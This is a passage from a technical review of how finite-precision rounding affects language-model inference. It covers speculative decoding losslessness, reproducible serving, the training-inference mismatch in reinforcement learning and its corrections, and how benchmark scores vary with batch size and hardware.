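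*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) tested Orthrus, a system that adds a drafting component to an otherwise unchanged Qwen3-1.7B. The paper compared Orthrus's greedy answers of up to 128 tokens on 1,190 prompts with those of Qwen3-1.7B alone. The answers were identical for 45% of prompts in bf16, 87% in fp16 and 100% in fp32, so the mismatches came from limited numerical precision. In bf16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched but only 11% of English poems did, probably because poems contain more near-ties between candidate tokens. Answers that were less predictable to the model were less likely to match, even after controlling for length and type of text.

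In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) investigated where the rounding differences come from. They ran Qwen3-0.6B in bf16 and drafted up to four tokens at a time by copying from earlier in the text. Of 150 greedy answers, 90 differed from ordinary one-token decoding, while repeating 60 of the one-token runs gave identical answers. In all 90, the margin at the first difference was 0.25 or less.

In a teacher-forced test on school mathematics problems, the block pass changed the top token at 37 of 5,253 positions, or 0.7%. If these changes were independent, about 59% of 125-token answers would contain at least one. But only 41% of the mathematics answers changed in free-running generation, which again suggests that near-ties between top tokens cluster in certain texts.

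Khan and R had the program recheck doubtful tokens, those with a margin of 0.375 or less, by computing them again in a one-token pass. With this change, 58 of 100 answers still differed from the reference run, compared with 61 before. The one-token pass was still reading keys and values that earlier block passes had written to the cache. Even when the program rechecked exactly the tokens that differed from the reference run, which no real system could identify, 49 answers differed. Recomputing the cache for the whole answer, one token at a time, before each recheck removed every difference, but it took 7.2 passes of the main model per token, compared with one in ordinary decoding.

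A solution that needed less compute was to give every pass the same width. The program always processed five positions and filled any empty ones with a dummy token. All 100 answers were then the same with and without drafts, and drafting reduced the number of passes to 0.75 per token. But 66 of the 100 answers still differed from those produced by one-token decoding.

One-token decoding chose a different top token from an fp32 version of the model at 34 of 5,380 positions, while the block pass did so at 24. The gap is too small to show that the block pass is more accurate, but it gives no reason to treat the one-token result as the correct one.

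### A looped model and the missing reference

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences in looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. One such model, Huginn-0125, has two opening layers, four core layers that it runs 32 times, and two closing layers, so it applies 132 layers in sequence using the weights of eight. Each loop stores its own keys and values.

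A looped model can draft for itself by running fewer loops. Lu and colleagues had Huginn draft four tokens with four loops each and then check them in one block with all 32 loops. In exact arithmetic, this would produce the same greedy text as sequential decoding, but in bf16 the two methods agreed on only 20 of 32 texts. Repeated runs were bitwise identical once the researchers had switched off cuDNN's attention kernel, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the differences.

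They also tried a smaller cache that keeps only the last loop's keys and values, which creates a structural mismatch. In sequential decoding, a token reads the last loop's keys for every earlier token, but in a block, the last loop hasn't yet run for the other drafted tokens. Given the same preceding text, the block and sequential predictions were 1.37 times as far apart as with the full cache. Yet 28 of 32 texts matched, more than with the full cache, so a count of matching texts in a small sample is weak evidence of whether a mismatch is structural.

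Lu and colleagues ran separate tests on another looped model, Ouro-1.4B, which runs 24 layers four times. The tests used teacher forcing and compared log-probabilities instead of whole texts. The table gives the largest differences between one-token and five-token passes on the same type of chip.

| Test on Ouro-1.4B | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| First position after each of two prompts | 0.227 and 0.125 | about 0.00001 in both |
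| Two recorded texts, without drafting | 0.733 and 1.331 | 0.00026 and 0.00065 |
| 16 runs with drafting and a reduced cache | 0.313 to 4.410 | at most 0.00065 |

A difference of 1.331 means that one computation gave a token 3.8 times the probability that the other gave it. These are the largest differences found, however. The most likely token changed only once in each of the two recorded texts in bf16 and never in fp32. The differences in those texts were 2,000 to 2,800 times smaller in fp32, which suggests that rounding caused them. For the 16 runs with drafting, the researchers set a limit of 0.03 in advance. Every run exceeded it in bf16 but met it when repeated in fp32.

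Lu and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls speculative decoding in bf16 lossless has to state the reference computation. Otherwise the claim is ambiguous, because the same model can produce different text in one-token and five-token passes. Khan and R's fixed-width decoder, for example, is lossless relative to plain decoding at width five but not at width one. A complete claim would also specify the number format, the hardware and software, and how the program filled the cache. Koziev and colleagues add that it should specify whether the exact text has to match or only the benchmark score.

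### When a different text is good enough

The changed text may be no worse. Chen and colleagues wrote that the samples should come from the same distribution even though the texts differ. On a programming test, Chinchilla solved 45.1% of problems with ordinary sampling and 47.0% with speculative sampling. Koziev and colleagues found no systematic loss on mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Khan and R compared 52 pairs of differing answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the chosen option matched in every pair.

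This reply is usually enough for someone who wants one good answer. Two random samples would differ anyway, and under greedy decoding the text changes where the model has almost no preference between two tokens. But the reply holds only if the differences are small and don't push the text in a particular direction. Rounding can violate this condition, as the longer answers from models with a bf16 recurrent state show.

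Buggy implementations also fail to meet this condition, and benchmark scores may not reveal the bugs. When Li and colleagues added a bias to some of a system's logits, the change in task accuracy was indistinguishable from zero. They therefore had the standard system rescore every output token in a teacher-forced pass. When the standard system rescored its own text this way, it disagreed at 0.72% of tokens, almost all of them near-ties. Their test rejects a new system if its output produces clearly more disagreements than this baseline, or more disagreements where the margin is large.

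When a server checks drafts for several texts together, one text may keep five tokens and another only one, so their positions no longer line up. *Batch speculative decoding Done right* (2025) reports that some fast implementations handle this incorrectly and produce corrupted text. When the positions were tracked correctly, 95% of outputs in batches of eight matched ordinary decoding, and the paper attributes the remaining mismatches to rounding.

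The reply also doesn't help someone who needs to get the same text again, for example to reproduce a fault or check a logged answer. It is less convincing when a model controls other software, because one changed token could alter a command and everything that follows. Koziev and colleagues didn't test this case or long reasoning.

### LLM-42: a checking pass that makes text reproducible

*LLM-42* uses the same loop for a different purpose. The main model drafts the tokens itself, using fast kernels whose rounding varies with the server's load, and the checking pass removes the effect of that variation.

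Suppose the server checks four positions at a time. It prefills the prompt in a reproducible way, which gives a confirmed first token, and then decodes three more tokens in ordinary batches. It processes all four tokens again in a block of fixed shape. If the block pass predicts the same three tokens, the server confirms them and adds the next token from the same pass. If the second of the three differs, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the block pass's choice, and discards the third. It then resumes decoding after the replacement token. Users see only confirmed tokens.

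In either case, the server also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass. Khan and R's failed repair shows that this is necessary, because later tokens would otherwise read entries whose rounding depended on the load. A rollback can move a token to a different slot in the next block, so the kernels must be position-invariant, like those CoRun relies on.

This method doesn't depend on the hidden assumption in speculative decoding, because it uses the checking pass as the reference. The text only has to match other runs of the same procedure, not one-token decoding. The drafts differ from the reference only through rounding, so the server can check 32 to 64 tokens at once, while speculative decoding typically drafts two to eight.

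The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B had to roll back when all 4,096 requests in a workload required reproducible output. The server checked 64 tokens per request at a time.

| Workload | Rollbacks | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Long scientific articles | 3,351 | 10.97% |
| Chat conversations | 96 | 0.32% |
| 512-token prompts, 256-token answers | 0 | 0% |

On the articles, each rollback made the server recompute about 27 tokens, a little under half a block. These requests were all available at the start, which kept the batch size fairly steady. When requests arrived over time, the server typically recomputed more than 6% of tokens.

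Longer blocks take less time per token to check but require more recomputation after a mismatch. In one test with requests arriving over time, the share of recomputed tokens rose from 6.8% with blocks of 32 tokens to 46.4% with blocks of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short blocks from several requests in the same pass.

The main advantage over batch-invariant kernels is that requests that don't need deterministic output can skip the check. In the test where a single request that did need it cut throughput by more than half in SGLang's deterministic mode, LLM-42 lost about 2%. When every request needed it, LLM-42 still had higher throughput than that mode on all but one of eight workloads, where it was 6% slower. Its delays were longer, partly because each check pauses every request on the server. With 12 chat requests arriving per second, the slowest 1% took at least 34 seconds even with the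 best settings, compared with 28 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

LLM-42 also doesn't make prefill and decode give identical results. They sum terms in different orders, so the server can't reuse the cache from one turn of a conversation in the next. For the same reason, a single prefill of the finished text may not reproduce the logits from the checking passes bit for bit.

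## Reinforcement learning, where text is sampled token by token and rescored in parallel

The parallel pass is used to choose which tokens to keep in speculative decoding, but in reinforcement learning it determines how the model's weights change, so a mismatch can affect every answer the model writes afterwards. Small differences in token probabilities can make a training run collapse. In one controlled comparison, a run that deteriorated with an ordinary sampler kept improving when the sampler matched the training program exactly.

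### One program writes, another computes the update

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. For example, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a checker rewards the correct ones. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative advantage.

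Generating the answers can take most of the time in reinforcement learning. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 80%. Developers therefore use a serving program that decodes quickly, such as vLLM or SGLang. Updating the weights requires gradients, so a separate training program prefills the finished answers, recomputes the probability of every token, and calculates the new weights. It then sends them to the serving program for the next round.

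In exact arithmetic, the sampler and the training program would usually compute the same probabilities, though not for a model like ParaTTT, whose parallel form is approximate. In practice they run different kernels, and sometimes use different number formats, so their probabilities differ. This is called the training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in bf16. The sampler wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". When the training program rescored this text, it gave the highest probability after "states", 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

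### How the mismatch biases the update

Let q(v) be the sampler's probability for token v and p(v) the trainer's. REINFORCE, the simplest method, moves the weights in the direction

advantage × ∇ log p(v)

for each sampled token v, where ∇ log p(v) is the direction that raises the token's log-probability fastest. If every possible next token has the same advantage, there is no reason to prefer one over another, and the average update should be zero. It is zero when the sampler and the trainer agree, because probabilities always sum to one:

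Σᵥ p(v) ∇ log p(v) = Σᵥ ∇p(v) = 0

If the tokens come from q instead, the average update to the logit of token v is the advantage times (q(v) − p(v)), which usually isn't zero.

Suppose the trainer gives tokens X and Y probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while the sampler gives them 0.55 and 0.45. If both tokens have an advantage of 1, the update lowers the logit of X and raises the logit of Y, each by 0.05 times the learning rate, which moves the trainer towards the sampler. If both have an advantage of −1, the update has the opposite sign and moves the two programs further apart.

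In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) call this push the drift. Subtracting the average reward doesn't remove the drift. It makes advantages average zero over all the answers to a problem, but they still tend to be positive at positions on the way to a correct answer and negative after a mistake.

### Weighting tokens by the probability ratio

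Importance sampling corrects the bias by multiplying each token's contribution by p(v)/q(v). This gives less weight to tokens that the sampler draws too often and more to those it draws too rarely. In the example, X gets a weight of 1.09 and Y a weight of 0.89, and the average push on the logit of X becomes 0.55 × 1.09 × 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.89 × 0.60 = 0.

A full correction has to cover the whole answer, because a different early token leads to different later text. The answer's weight is then the product of the ratios for all its tokens, which can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few such answers would dominate the update.

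Many developers therefore use truncated importance sampling, which weights each token by its own ratio and caps the weight:

weight = min(p(v)/q(v), C)

The cap C is often 2 or 3. Capping makes the updates less erratic but brings back some bias, because tokens above the cap get too little weight. Single-token ratios also don't correct for the earlier text. Another option is to leave out tokens whose ratio is too large, or to reject whole answers whose total mismatch is too large.

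### The same training with and without a mismatch

Training runs can also collapse from causes such as a bad learning rate or a flawed reward. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a sampler that uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels. Its log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, on math problems, once with vLLM as the sampler and once with VeXact. They validated both runs on the 2024 AIME.

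| | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Validation reward | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280. The VeXact run kept improving and ended well above the level the vLLM run had reached before declining, so the mismatch may also have slowed learning before it did obvious harm. Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model (one without experts), was also much more stable with VeXact. These runs used no correction for the mismatch, so they show that it can ruin training, but not that exact matching is the only way to prevent this.

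Thinking Machines had earlier compared both remedies on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With neither remedy, the loss spiked around step 318 and the reward collapsed. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and the KL divergence between sampler and trainer stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. It also went smoothly when the two programs matched bit for bit, which made the divergence exactly zero.

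### Where the old probability comes from

GRPO, a widely used method, can make several updates from one batch of answers. After the first update, the current weights are no longer the ones that wrote the text, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by

r = current probability / old probability

and stops pushing a token further once r has moved too far from 1 in the intended direction. The current probability comes from the trainer. For the old one, the trainer can either rescore the text with the old weights (recomputation) or use the probability that the sampler recorded (bypass).

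Zhong and colleagues found that recomputation and bypass both failed with vLLM. On Qwen3-1.7B, VeXact kept the training reward at around 0.93. With recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it dropped to about 0.4 and did not collapse further. VeXact was also more stable in tests with other random seeds, another set of problems and a small Llama model.

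With recomputation, the sampler's probabilities don't appear in r, so the update is computed as if the trainer had generated the text. The resulting error differed in size between tokens with positive and negative advantages, so it was a systematic bias and not just noise.

Bypass uses the right denominator but still improves the trainer's version of the model, so an update that makes a token more likely in the trainer can make it less likely in the sampler. Zhong and colleagues tested this by rescoring old answers after each update. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, the log-probability of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage. With VeXact, none did, which is surprising because all tokens share the same weights and an update that helps one can easily hurt another. The test covers only the start of one run, so the 17.3% rate may not be typical.

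Truncated importance sampling repairs recomputation because, below the cap, the trainer's old probability cancels:

(trainer's old / sampler's old) × (trainer's current / trainer's old) = trainer's current / sampler's old

Zhong and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, which drops an answer if its accumulated mismatch exceeds a threshold. It worked better when they measured the mismatch between the two programs' old probabilities than when they used r, which also includes changes due to learning. Combining this filter with truncated importance sampling gave a learning curve close to VeXact's.

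### Why average KL divergence can miss the problem

Developers often watch the KL divergence for signs of trouble. They usually estimate it from the sampled tokens, for example as the average of r − 1 − log r. In the recomputation run, this estimate stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward had already fallen by more than half. This is probably because r in this mode compares the trainer with its own earlier weights, not with the sampler. In the bypass run, where r includes the sampler's probabilities, the estimate rose noticeably.

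An average can also hide rare large errors. If one token in 10,000 has a ratio of 2 and the others match exactly, the estimate is only about 0.00003. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the share of tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two. This share exceeded 10% in one run when it crashed at step 60, and stayed below 0.01% in the stabilised runs.

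Comparing the sampler with the trainer directly may give some warning of a collapse. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the mismatch grew before every collapse in their tests. But in the Thinking Machines experiment, divergence spiked at about the same time as the crash.

Even a direct comparison can miss a failure if it covers only text that the sampler generated. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a sampler that kept its initial weights. Two of three runs with one set of corrections ended with lower accuracy than the model had before training, but the divergence measured on the sampler's text looked normal. The trained model had shifted towards tokens that the sampler hardly ever drew. The researchers saw this shift only when they had the trained model generate its own answers.

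### More precise arithmetic, or just matching arithmetic

The developer MiniMax reduced the mismatch in 2025 by computing the output layer, which produces the logits, in fp32. This makes the last step more precise but can't undo rounding errors from earlier layers. Qi and colleagues cite two later investigations in which training collapsed despite an fp32 output layer.

One remedy is to use fp16 instead of bf16 for both sampling and rescoring, because fp16 has smaller rounding errors. In a test with answers sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mismatch in the log-probability of whole answers was about 24 times smaller in fp16.

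They then trained that model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. With a good training method, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them. The table gives the highest training accuracy in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no mismatch correction | bf16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
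| GRPO, truncated importance sampling | bf16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
| GRPO, whole-answer correction | bf16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with importance sampling | fp16 | 99% | stable |

Using fp16 made the sampler and trainer agree more closely, and the benefit seems to come from that rather than from fp16 making the model itself better. Before training, the model scored 29.9% on the 2024 AIME in bf16, 30.9% in fp16 and 28.4% in fp32. Training in bf16 was also stable when the sampler used fp32, but sampling then took nearly three times as long.

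Qiu and colleagues provide further evidence that agreement between the sampler and trainer matters more than precision. They trained Qwen3-30B with a sampler in FP8, an 8-bit format, because it speeds up sampling by 30% to 50%. With a bf16 trainer, the run crashed near step 700 despite truncated importance sampling, and the KL divergence rose above 5. An FP8 trainer was less precise, but its run stayed close to one that used bf16 throughout. On the dense model Qwen3-8B, an FP8 sampler and a bf16 trainer worked well as long as the run used truncated importance sampling.

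The main drawback of fp16 is its limited range. It can't store numbers above about 65,500, and very small gradients become zero. Training programs avoid the second problem by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Qi and colleagues expect the limited range to cause more difficulty in extremely large models.

The evidence that fp16 helps mixture-of-experts models is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that it improved stability and accuracy on Qwen3-30B with three training methods, all of which also corrected for the mismatch with probability ratios. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fp16 as the only correction on three mixture-of-experts models. Average accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points higher than in uncorrected runs, less than the variation between random seeds.

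### Replaying the sampler's expert choices

In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can also change which experts process a token when two experts' scores are nearly tied, and the layer's output then changes abruptly.

Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then used the training program Megatron to rescore the answers, which totaled roughly 20 million tokens. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for the dense model Qwen3-8B.

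Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the sampler used and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each expert gets from its own scores s:

weight of expert i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the recorded experts

Suppose the trainer gives experts 1, 2 and 3 scores of 2.00, 1.00 and 1.01 and has to choose two. On its own, it would choose 1 and 3. If the sampler chose 1 and 2, replay uses experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights still depend on the trainer's scores, so the router can keep learning.

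Replay halved the divergence to 0.00075, removing nearly 90% of the excess over the dense model's. It also prevented every crash in the tests below, which each ran for up to 180 steps. Scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Method | Fine-tuned model: score | Fine-tuned model: crash | Base model: score | Base model: crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | step 60 | 61.7 | step 105 |
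| With truncated importance sampling | 66.2 | step 105 | 69.2 | none |
| With replay | 71.8 | none | 70.7 | none |
| With both | 70.1 | none | 69.2 | none |

Adding truncated importance sampling to replay didn't help and may have done slight harm. Choosing the best checkpoint by its benchmark score somewhat inflates all the results, but it should favour the runs that crashed, since it ignores their performance after the crash. Replay also worked on a multi-turn software-engineering task. Plain GRPO crashed after about 90 steps with a score of 31.8%, while the run with replay reached 38.6%.

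Replay made training 3.45% slower per token. The training system described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) supports replay and records one 32-bit integer per token, layer and chosen expert. For a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token, the record of a 30,000-token answer would need about 46 megabytes.

Replay can also interfere with learning. It makes the two programs use the same experts, but as the router changes during training, the recorded experts may no longer be the ones it would choose. Part of the update then applies to a route that the current model wouldn't take. *PR2* (2026) warns that fixed routes may keep gradients from reaching experts that would become active after later updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting gradient bias by comparing replayed routes with the trainer's own.

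### How much comes from expert choices

Yu and colleagues measured how far vLLM's logits differ from those of a standard bf16 training program at 6,000 positions. They tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and used a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B, as a control.

| | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of logit differences | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
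| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

On average, the two programs chose different experts in 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. The logit differences were larger when more layers differed. Even at positions where all the expert choices agreed, the standard deviation was 0.240, three times the dense model's.

Yu and colleagues conclude that routing amplifies the mismatch but isn't its only source. Routing disagreements at earlier positions probably explain some of the remainder, because they change the cached keys and values that later tokens read, and almost every token had such a disagreement earlier in its text. Replay would also remove these earlier disagreements, which may be why it brought Qwen3-30B so close to a dense model in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the two studies, since they used different models and measures.

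### Rounding or outdated weights?

Many training systems don't make the sampler wait for every update. It may continue writing with old weights while the trainer moves on, and this also makes p and q differ. Li and colleagues separate the two effects by having the trainer score the text once more with the sampler's old weights:

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag, caused only by outdated weights, and the second is the numerical discrepancy, caused only by differences between the programs.

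They trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, three times in each condition. In one condition, the sampler used FP8. In another, it used bf16 but kept its initial weights throughout. With the FP8 sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token. With the outdated sampler, it was below 0.001, while the policy lag grew by two orders of magnitude. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles after training. Training with an up-to-date bf16 sampler gave 46.5%, and the untrained model scored 8.2%.

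| Correction | FP8 sampler | Sampler with outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Subtracting the drift | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Subtracting the drift works well against rounding because rounding adds roughly the same bias at every step. Policy lag is harder to control because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. Correcting the updates with probability ratios stops this buildup, but only while most of the ratios stay close to 1.

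Li and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which falls as the ratios spread out. As a share of the batch, it equals one divided by the average squared ratio. On Qwen3-1.7B, truncated importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when this measure fell below one half. They therefore combined several corrections and sent the sampler new weights whenever the measure fell below that threshold. Accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 0.5% for truncated importance sampling alone and 57.6% for training with an always up-to-date sampler.

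Outdated weights did far more damage than rounding in this study, but the comparison exaggerates their importance because the sampler received no new weights for 40 steps, whereas asynchronous systems often limit how far the sampler can fall behind. If a system updates the sampler before every batch and makes only one update per batch, there is no policy lag, so the mismatch must have another source. The VeXact experiment with REINFORCE worked this way.

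Li and colleagues use a bf16 sampler as their standard of correct training. Its small numerical discrepancy did no visible harm in 40 steps, but this doesn't show that it is safe over longer runs. In the VeXact experiment, the decline began only after step 280. The discrepancy may also grow during a long run. Qiu and colleagues saw the mismatch grow steadily in mixture-of-experts models, even when both programs used bf16, and attribute this to the programs routing tokens to different experts increasingly often.

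### Altered samples and retokenised text

Top-p sampling can cause a mismatch even without rounding differences or outdated weights. It draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9, so a token with a probability of 0.45 is drawn half the time. If the sampler reports 0.45, its q is 0.9 times the true value. The sampler also never draws the excluded tokens, and weighting can't make up for their absence.

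Retokenisation can change the sequence of tokens even when the text stays the same. Suppose the sampler writes "un" and "happy" as two tokens, and the system stores the answer as text. When the trainer converts it back, the tokenizer may produce a single token, "unhappy". The trainer would then compute the probability of a token that the sampler didn't choose. *T1* (2026), which trains models to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, passes the sampler's original token IDs to the trainer, so retokenised text never enters the training data.

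Choosing which answers to include can also bias a batch. For example, if a system puts off the longest answers until a later batch, the current batch will have too many short ones, even when every token probability is right.

Li and colleagues list these problems but eliminated them from their experiments by sampling from the full distribution and passing on the original token IDs. Their results therefore separate the effect of rounding from that of outdated weights, but don't measure how much altered samples or retokenised text contribute in systems without these precautions. Unlike rounding, these problems can be avoided completely by keeping accurate records of what the sampler did.

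### A badly chosen correction can be worse than none

The same difference in logits has very different effects on the probability ratio, depending on how confident the model is. Yu and colleagues write the ratio as

p/q = p + (1 − p)eᵋ

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). If ε is 1, the ratio is 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens, although the programs disagree about equally strongly on confident ones. Yu and colleagues instead cap eᵋ, which gives uncertain tokens a higher limit and confident ones a lower limit.

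Three mixture-of-experts models were trained on GSM8K, with three random seeds for each method. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Full ratio for each token | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated importance sampling, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
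| Cap on eᵋ | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The uncorrected runs didn't collapse here, but the mismatch seems to have made them improve somewhat less. The new cap gave the best average on all three models, though on two of them the improvement over no correction was less than two points.

The choice of threshold mattered more. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced the first model's average to 8.9%, well below its score before training. Adding a lower limit on the weights in the new method reduced the average to 6.0%. A correction can therefore lower scores more than the mismatch itself does.

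### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

There is good evidence that correction can be enough. In the Thinking Machines experiment, training was as smooth with importance weighting as with bitwise matching, and the best combination in the VeXact study came close to the exact reference. Correction is also unavoidable if the sampler uses outdated weights, since identical kernels can't make old weights give the same predictions as new ones. Many developers accept some lag because it lets the sampler and trainer run at the same time.

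The argument for removing the mismatch at its source is that users get the sampler's version of the model, while a corrected update improves the trainer's version. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) proposes judging each update by its effect on the sampler's version. Qi and colleagues call the difference between the two versions the deployment gap. In their tests, the best corrected bf16 run scored 34% on the 2024 AIME and the fp16 run scored 39%. Some of the difference in scores could reflect slower learning, because whole-answer corrections make the updates more erratic. Corrections also discard or down-weight answers that took time to generate, and their thresholds need tuning.

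Matching the training sampler helps users only if the deployed program computes the same probabilities. A provider that later compresses the weights or moves the model to different chips introduces a new mismatch that careful training cannot remove.

Using fp16 didn't slow training in tests by Qi and colleagues, and replay slowed it by only a few percent. Bitwise matching usually slows training more, although Detent achieved it with only a small slowdown. For dense models, matching number formats and moderately capping the ratios may be enough. The case for replay or exact matching is stronger for mixture-of-experts models, because truncated importance sampling alone failed in two of the studies.

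A developer without enough compute for exact matching throughout training could still use it in a trial run to tune a correction that needs less compute, as Zhong and colleagues suggest. But the trial would have to run for hundreds of steps, because the damage can appear late.

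## Benchmark scores that change with batch size and hardware

Some benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) have the model score given answers in parallel, while others have it write its own answers token by token. Rounding barely affects scores from the parallel pass, but it can change a score by many points when the model writes long answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer the same 30 mathematics problems six times with greedy decoding, changing only the batch size and the number of GPUs. The model solved between 11 and 16 problems per run.

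### Scoring a given answer and writing a new one

Likelihood scoring uses the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, without having the model generate any. For a multiple-choice question, the test program appends each option to the question, prefills the result and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. It takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Perplexity tests work the same way but score only one text.

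Rounding can change such an answer only if the top two options are almost tied. Suppose the best option's lead over the second is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across 1,000 questions, and rounding shifts each lead by 0.02 in a random direction. About ten questions have a lead smaller than 0.02, and rounding reduces the lead in about half of them, so around five answers change. Some of those changes are from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. A changed answer also has no effect on the next question.

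When a model writes its own reasoning, one flipped token can lead it to a different method or a different mistake, and a long answer has many tokens that could flip.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding changes the probability of the top token at positions where all runs had generated the same text so far, which is in effect a teacher-forced comparison. The standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in bf16 and less than 0.1 in fp16. Shifts of that size would rarely matter in likelihood scoring, but almost every long answer changed in the same bf16 experiments.

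### Twelve ways to run the same test

The study tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama), with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, and two ordinary instruction-tuned models with a limit of 2,048. The benchmarks were the 2024 AIME (30 problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and easy, medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

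Each model answered every problem in 12 configurations, with either two or four Nvidia A100 or L40S chips and a batch size of 8, 16 or 32. The researchers ran all 12 in bf16, fp16 and fp32. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations, with accuracy in percentage points and length in tokens.

| Model | AIME accuracy: bf16 / fp16 / fp32 | MATH500 accuracy: bf16 / fp16 / fp32 | AIME answer length: bf16 / fp16 / fp32 |
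|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen | 9.2 / 5.7 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 0.1 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| R1-Llama | 4.6 / 6.0 / 0 | 1.6 / 0.7 / 0.2 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.4 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 / 1.3 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest of these figures as a variation of up to 9% in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These are standard deviations, so the highest and lowest results were further apart. With four L40S chips, R1-Qwen's AIME accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the three batch sizes. The test has 30 problems, so the best and worst batch sizes must have differed by seven or eight correct answers.

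In bf16, both reasoning models gave at least two different answers to every AIME problem. R1-Qwen's answers first differed after 46 tokens on average, so the model wrote almost all of its reasoning after that point. In fp16, the first difference came after 430 tokens.

A very small numerical difference can make two runs choose different tokens. In one recorded case, a bf16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" a probability of 43.91%. That ratio corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is a single bf16 step for numbers between 16 and 32. In another run, the two logits were equal, both tokens had a probability of about 46.6%, and the model chose "have".

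The researchers found no clear pattern in which settings made accuracy less stable, partly because a flipped token does not always change whether the final answer is right.

### What fp32 and LayerCast achieved

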